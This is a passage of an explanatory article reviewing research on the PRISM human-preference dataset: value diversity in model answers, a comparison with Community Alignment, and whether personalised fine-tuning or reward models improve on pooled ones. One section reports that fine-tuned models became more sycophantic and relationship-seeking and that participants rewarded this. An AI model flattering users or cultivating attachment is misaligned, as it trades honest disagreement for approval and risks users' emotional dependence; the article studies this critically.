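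The 41% figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. It doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. Americans chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time, and even in India, where it was least popular, people chose it 35% of the time. The main analysis leaves those choices out because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave people two options of that kind. When the researchers included them, scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people remained on the survival side.

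Leaving them out also makes individual positions noisy. If the default was equally popular on all prompts, the average American's position is based on five or six choices, or about three per dimension. People choosing at random would also be widely scattered, so the survey probably overstates how much individuals differ in their values.

The evidence that models' answers are alike doesn't depend on these scores. When the researchers drew four answers independently from one model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time, averaged across models. Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which a model writes the candidate responses together so that they differ. The prompt can simply ask for four responses that "represent diverse values". This raised the figures to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers.

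### Retraining on PRISM's prompts

Zhang and colleagues chose PRISM for their main test because they considered it the most diverse open preference dataset. If training failed there, they could not easily blame a narrow pool of raters or irrelevant topics. They took 6,071 opening prompts, used 5,463 for training and kept 608 for testing. They then prepared three sets of candidate responses to the same prompts:

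- four independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B;
- the original PRISM answers, drawn from 21 models;
- four answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together, using negatively correlated sampling.

The researchers replaced the participants' ratings with a judge based on GPT-4o, which picked the answer in each set that best expressed each of the four values. They then tried to teach each value to two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The simplest method, prompt steering, put ten examples of preferred answers in the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. The other two methods started from that fine-tuned model and added either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and learns from their relative scores.

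Finally, the judge compared each trained model with the original on the test prompts. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table gives the range of win rates across the three fine-tuning methods and both model sizes.

| Value taught | One model, independent answers | Original PRISM answers | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
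| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%. That range fits the results for traditional and survival values well, but secular-rational values reached 70% at best, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way. Models also learned survival values to some extent from the original PRISM answers. Prompt steering produced smaller gains, and when the researchers steered the smaller model towards survival values, negatively correlated answers scored 43%, compared with 49% for PRISM's answers.

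The judge applied the same standard throughout, so inconsistent raters can't explain the weak results. The prompts can't either, because they were the same in all three conditions. The remaining explanation is that the candidate responses were too similar for training to make use of their differences. Adding more models hardly helped, since responses from 21 models expressed much the same values as responses from one.

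The experiment didn't use PRISM's real scores, so it can't show what can be learned from them about other preferences, such as for length, tone or fewer refusals. It was also a favourable test for negatively correlated sampling, because the prompt asked for diverse values and the judge looked for values. Zhang and colleagues say their positive result is weaker than their negative one because they tested only these two dimensions.

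Later work sometimes describes the finding imprecisely. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another dataset on values, cites it as showing that PRISM lacks "value diversity", but the experiment showed this about the answers, not the participants. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a dataset can have diverse participants and still restrict the opinions they can express.

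### PRISM and Community Alignment compared

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build the Community Alignment dataset, which they collected in two waves in 2025. In this table, a comparison means one turn in which a person judged a set of answers.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
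| Countries of residence | 37 | 5 |
| Raters per prompt | usually 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| What people recorded | a score for every answer | the best of four answers |

Community Alignment is better than PRISM for studying one person's preferences in depth, working in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and measuring how a group divides over a single prompt. Its participants also explained 44% of their individual choices, whereas PRISM's participants commented on whole conversations. Its sampling has problems too, since participants needed some English to follow the instructions and 69% of those in India were men. However, the researchers also released smaller subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity for all five countries.

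PRISM covers more countries than Community Alignment, but it has too little data from most of them to train a separate model for each, as *PLURAL* also notes. Its clearer advantages are the survey and the scores. In Community Alignment, participants choose only a single favourite, which leaves the other three answers unranked, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out.

PRISM also covers controversial subjects better. Community Alignment's researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to generate the shared prompts, which have ten or more raters each, and instructed it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights. Participants could raise politics in their own prompts, but those don't have the same overlap between raters. Neither dataset shows how a large group of people divides over the same answers to the same political question.

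## Whether knowing the individual improves the model

PRISM records who gave each score, so a developer can use it to train a model that answers each person differently. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues tested whether people prefer such a model. They brought back 530 of the original participants for PRISM-X and asked them to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 8 billion parameters;
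- the same model after pooled fine-tuning, which is ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings together;
- the same model after personalised fine-tuning, which also learned a separate representation of each participant;
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

Researchers usually test personalisation methods on simulated users. PRISM-X asked the people whose ratings had trained the models.

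### How personalised fine-tuning works

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers before processing it. In personalised fine-tuning, training also produces ten such lists for each participant, which the software places in front of the prompt like ten extra words, though they don't correspond to real ones. Each person's lists are a mixture of components that all users share, and training adjusts both the components and the mixtures. Someone with few ratings can therefore benefit from patterns in other people's ratings.

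The training objective extends the DPO formula. Let Δ(*u*) be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the other answer, when the model receives user *u*'s representation. Personalised DPO minimises:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(u)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(u_0)\big)\right]$$

The first term uses the representation of the person who gave the rating. The second uses a generic representation, *u*₀, which gives the model a default for new users. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

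If ten raters split seven to three over an answer about abortion, personalised DPO can learn a different preference for each group, which ordinary DPO cannot do. This helps with a new question only if people's past ratings predict how they will react to it.

### Four models compared blind

Each participant completed four rounds, one for each of the three conversation types from 2023 and a new one on emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw an answer from every model and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and stating the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

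| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with generic | Weekly payment compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from pooled fine-tuning. Participants rated the personalised model only 1.46 points higher than the pooled model. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in final rankings wasn't, and the differences in first choices and payments narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

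Even the 1.46 points may not come from knowing the individual. The two models had different training objectives, and the experiment never gave participants the personalised model with somebody else's representation, which would have shown whether their own mattered. The pooled model may also have adapted somewhat to individuals. Kirk and colleagues point out that if people returned to their 2023 topics and style, their prompts alone could have led it towards answers they liked. Everyone in the experiment had contributed training data, so the results don't show how well either model would suit people outside PRISM.

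The prompted model did worse than the generic one. Its versions had 8 or 70 billion parameters and were given either demographic details alone or those details plus a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the person's survey and conversations. The paper describes the differences between versions as minimal, yet ratings averaged 52 with demographics alone and 59 with the fuller profile. The generic model's average also works out at about 59, so the demographic descriptions seem to have caused the lower ratings.

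Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and didn't optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with the most capable models, so the result is weak evidence about commercial chatbots that put a user's history into the prompt.

### Length, flattery and warmth

The fine-tuned models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would pick the answer. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' extra 49 characters over the generic model would raise their odds by about 25%. Their odds were actually 31% higher with pooled fine-tuning and 46% higher with personalised fine-tuning, so length could account for most of the pooled model's advantage and roughly half of the personalised model's.

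The researchers' own adjustment for length gives similar results. The personalised model kept a significant lead over the generic one, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. The prompted model's disadvantage in first choices and rankings was no longer significant.

Fine-tuning also changed the tone of the answers. GPT-5.4 rated them from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two models on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (the AI presenting itself as a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 higher on specificity.

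Participants gave higher ratings to responses that showed more of each of the three traits, even after adjusting for length. One extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, one of sycophancy with 2.3, and one of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait increased in the fine-tuned models gives about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. If these associations are causal, sycophancy explains some of the fine-tuned models' appeal, but specificity explains more.

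When a model flattered more in one turn, the user tended to flatter slightly more in the next, and vice versa. Kirk and colleagues worry that people reward these traits within minutes but may be harmed by them over months, through emotional dependence or too little disagreement. PRISM-X did not follow participants long enough to test this.

### What people say and what they reward

The share of participants using a language model daily had risen from 5% to 32% since 2023, but their stated preferences had changed much less. When shown the instructions they had written for an AI two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted, though 47% chose to edit the text, usually only a little. This is a lenient test, because it is easy to agree with your own words. It also concerns their general wishes, so it doesn't show that they would score the same answer the same way again.

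Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the survey and scores from 2023. They measured 12 features of 29,347 opening answers and estimated how scores varied with each feature among answers to the same prompt. Length had the strongest association. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt. More refusal language was associated with a score 2.1 points lower.

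They then checked whether people gave higher scores to answers with the qualities they had prioritised in the survey. The result depended on how they measured those qualities:

- Simple text measures, such as counting cautionary phrases as a sign of safety, showed no detectable match with people's priorities.
- Combinations of all 12 features, weighted to predict how participants perceived an answer, showed a modest match.
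- Other participants' average perceptions of the model that wrote the answer showed the clearest match.

The problem may be the text measures rather than people's self-knowledge. For example, cautionary phrases were almost unrelated to how safe participants thought an answer was. The match with other people's perceptions was also small in absolute terms. When someone's priority on a quality was one standard deviation higher, the same advantage on that quality was worth about 0.9 points more.

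People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their ranking of abstract qualities such as factuality and creativity didn't predict this. Developers would probably learn more about how long answers should be by asking about length directly.

Participants in PRISM-X also found personalisation more acceptable when it used what they had deliberately told the system, through ratings or stated preferences, than when the system inferred their preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. The average acceptability scores were 74 and 53 out of 100, respectively.

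### Predicting one person's choices

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's survey answers. The simulated users recovered the overall ranking of the models almost perfectly, although one version swapped the top two. They were much worse at identifying an individual's favourite, getting it right in 40% of trials when they read the person's real conversations and 32% when they held their own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. The real participants' ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 69% of trials. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the model listed first as best 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time. A personalisation method that works for simulated users may therefore not work for real people.

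Chen and colleagues tried to predict how participants ranked the opening answers in conversations held out from training. A pooled model with no information about the rater correctly predicted the order of 65.8% of answer pairs. The researchers then added different kinds of information.

| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add requests and comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
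| Add the person's liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add personal weights on features such as length | −0.02 |
| Add survey priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one more correct pair in 800. Only the gain from people's comments was distinguishable from zero, and that was before any correction for testing 12 sources of information. Adding demographics probably lowered accuracy because the model learned chance patterns that didn't hold for other people.

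Pooled models have also done well in other tests on PRISM. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 723 PRISM participants, keeping only answer pairs on which automated judges disagreed. Pooled reward models got 62–64% of choices right, while three existing personalised methods got 54–58%. The pooled models had an advantage, though, because they could train on the full dataset rather than the filtered one.

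Ryan and colleagues found that personal information helped when the judge had not been trained on PRISM. They had a language model analyze a person's past choices, write a description of that person and select useful examples. With examples alone, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge improved from 54.4% to 57.8%. But when they added descriptions or examples to the pooled reward models, any change was within the margin of error.

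*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also reports a positive result. It describes each person's taste as a set of weights on about 40 ready-made attributes, such as "concise" and "emotional". With 40 examples per person, this method predicted choices well, while reward models trained on the same examples did little better than chance. The test covered only six PRISM participants, chosen because they each had more than 50 answer pairs, and didn't compare the method with a reward model trained on everybody's ratings, which is the harder standard.

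*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average improvement of 2.31% on personalised benchmarks that include PRISM. Its reward model writes a profile of the user and a marking scheme before it scores an answer. Averaging several marking schemes and borrowing the preferences of similar users added a further 3%. Averaging several judgements can make a generic judge more accurate too, so the full gain can't be credited to personal information.

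One apparent success was largely a software error. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) represented each person's taste as a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions and reported better predictions for both familiar and new users. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRe's released code formatted preferred answers as ordinary text but rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. After this was fixed, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the generic reward model it started from.

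Personal data can also improve predicted scores without improving predicted choices. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a pooled reward model on PRISM, then adjusted its predictions for how generously each person scored and how wide a range of the slider they used. The typical error fell 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. The model still ranked 68.3% of answer pairs correctly, the same share as before, because shifting or stretching a person's whole scale doesn't change which answer scores higher. Demographics were again a poor substitute for individual ratings. Gender was the only characteristic reliably linked to these scoring habits, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in how generous people were.

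### Why the gains are small

Part of the reason is that most people in PRISM liked longer, relevant answers and disliked refusals, which a pooled model can learn from everybody at once. Pooled models still get about a third of choices wrong, and these errors may come from individual taste as well as inconsistency. In PRISM-X, people's ratings and rankings gave different favourites in 31% of trials, even within one sitting.

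People in the data did differ in their preferences. Chen and colleagues estimated that the average weight on length was 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. A less precise statistical method that made fewer assumptions couldn't confirm these differences over length. People also differed reliably in their reactions to refusals, lists and badly formed text. These differences are mostly about style, and the text measures were too crude to reveal much about differences in values.

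With a median of six conversations per person, it's hard to tell who has which taste. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately, the two sets had an average correlation of only 0.02. Even when they simulated participants whose tastes really differed by the estimated amount, the correlation for length was only 0.04. By a standard formula for how reliability grows with more data, each person would need roughly 65 such conversations before half the variation in estimated length weights reflected real differences.

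Longer histories haven't solved the problem so far. Eldagla and colleagues developed a method that splits each person's preferences into a shared part and a personal part. The personal part gave no reliable improvement on PRISM or on Community Alignment, where the 200 people studied had a median of 225 answer pairs each. Restricting the Community Alignment test to the 37 people with at least 250 pairs didn't help. That dataset's candidate responses were also designed to differ more than PRISM's, so neither short histories nor similar answers can fully explain the result.

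The method could find personal preferences when they were strong and simple. The researchers divided PRISM participants into two artificial groups with opposite tastes and altered the numerical representations of the answers to match. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss preferences that are weaker or encoded differently in the representations. Those representations came from a reward model trained to judge general quality, so they may leave out the features people disagree about.

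Most prompts in PRISM have only one rater, which also makes the dataset unsuitable for some methods, such as the one in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025).

Personalised methods have done better where the answers differ mainly in how well they suit one person. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an AI write pairs of answers to questions from outside PRISM, one meeting a user's requirements and the other avoiding them. Two personalised reward models beat a pooled one by 6 to 10 percentage points on lifestyle and society questions, but not on arts questions. Several generic reward models, which had no information about the user, scored higher than the personalised ones, so the requirements must have overlapped with what makes an answer good for anyone. The preferred answer in each pair was also set by the AI's instructions rather than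 chosen by a real user.
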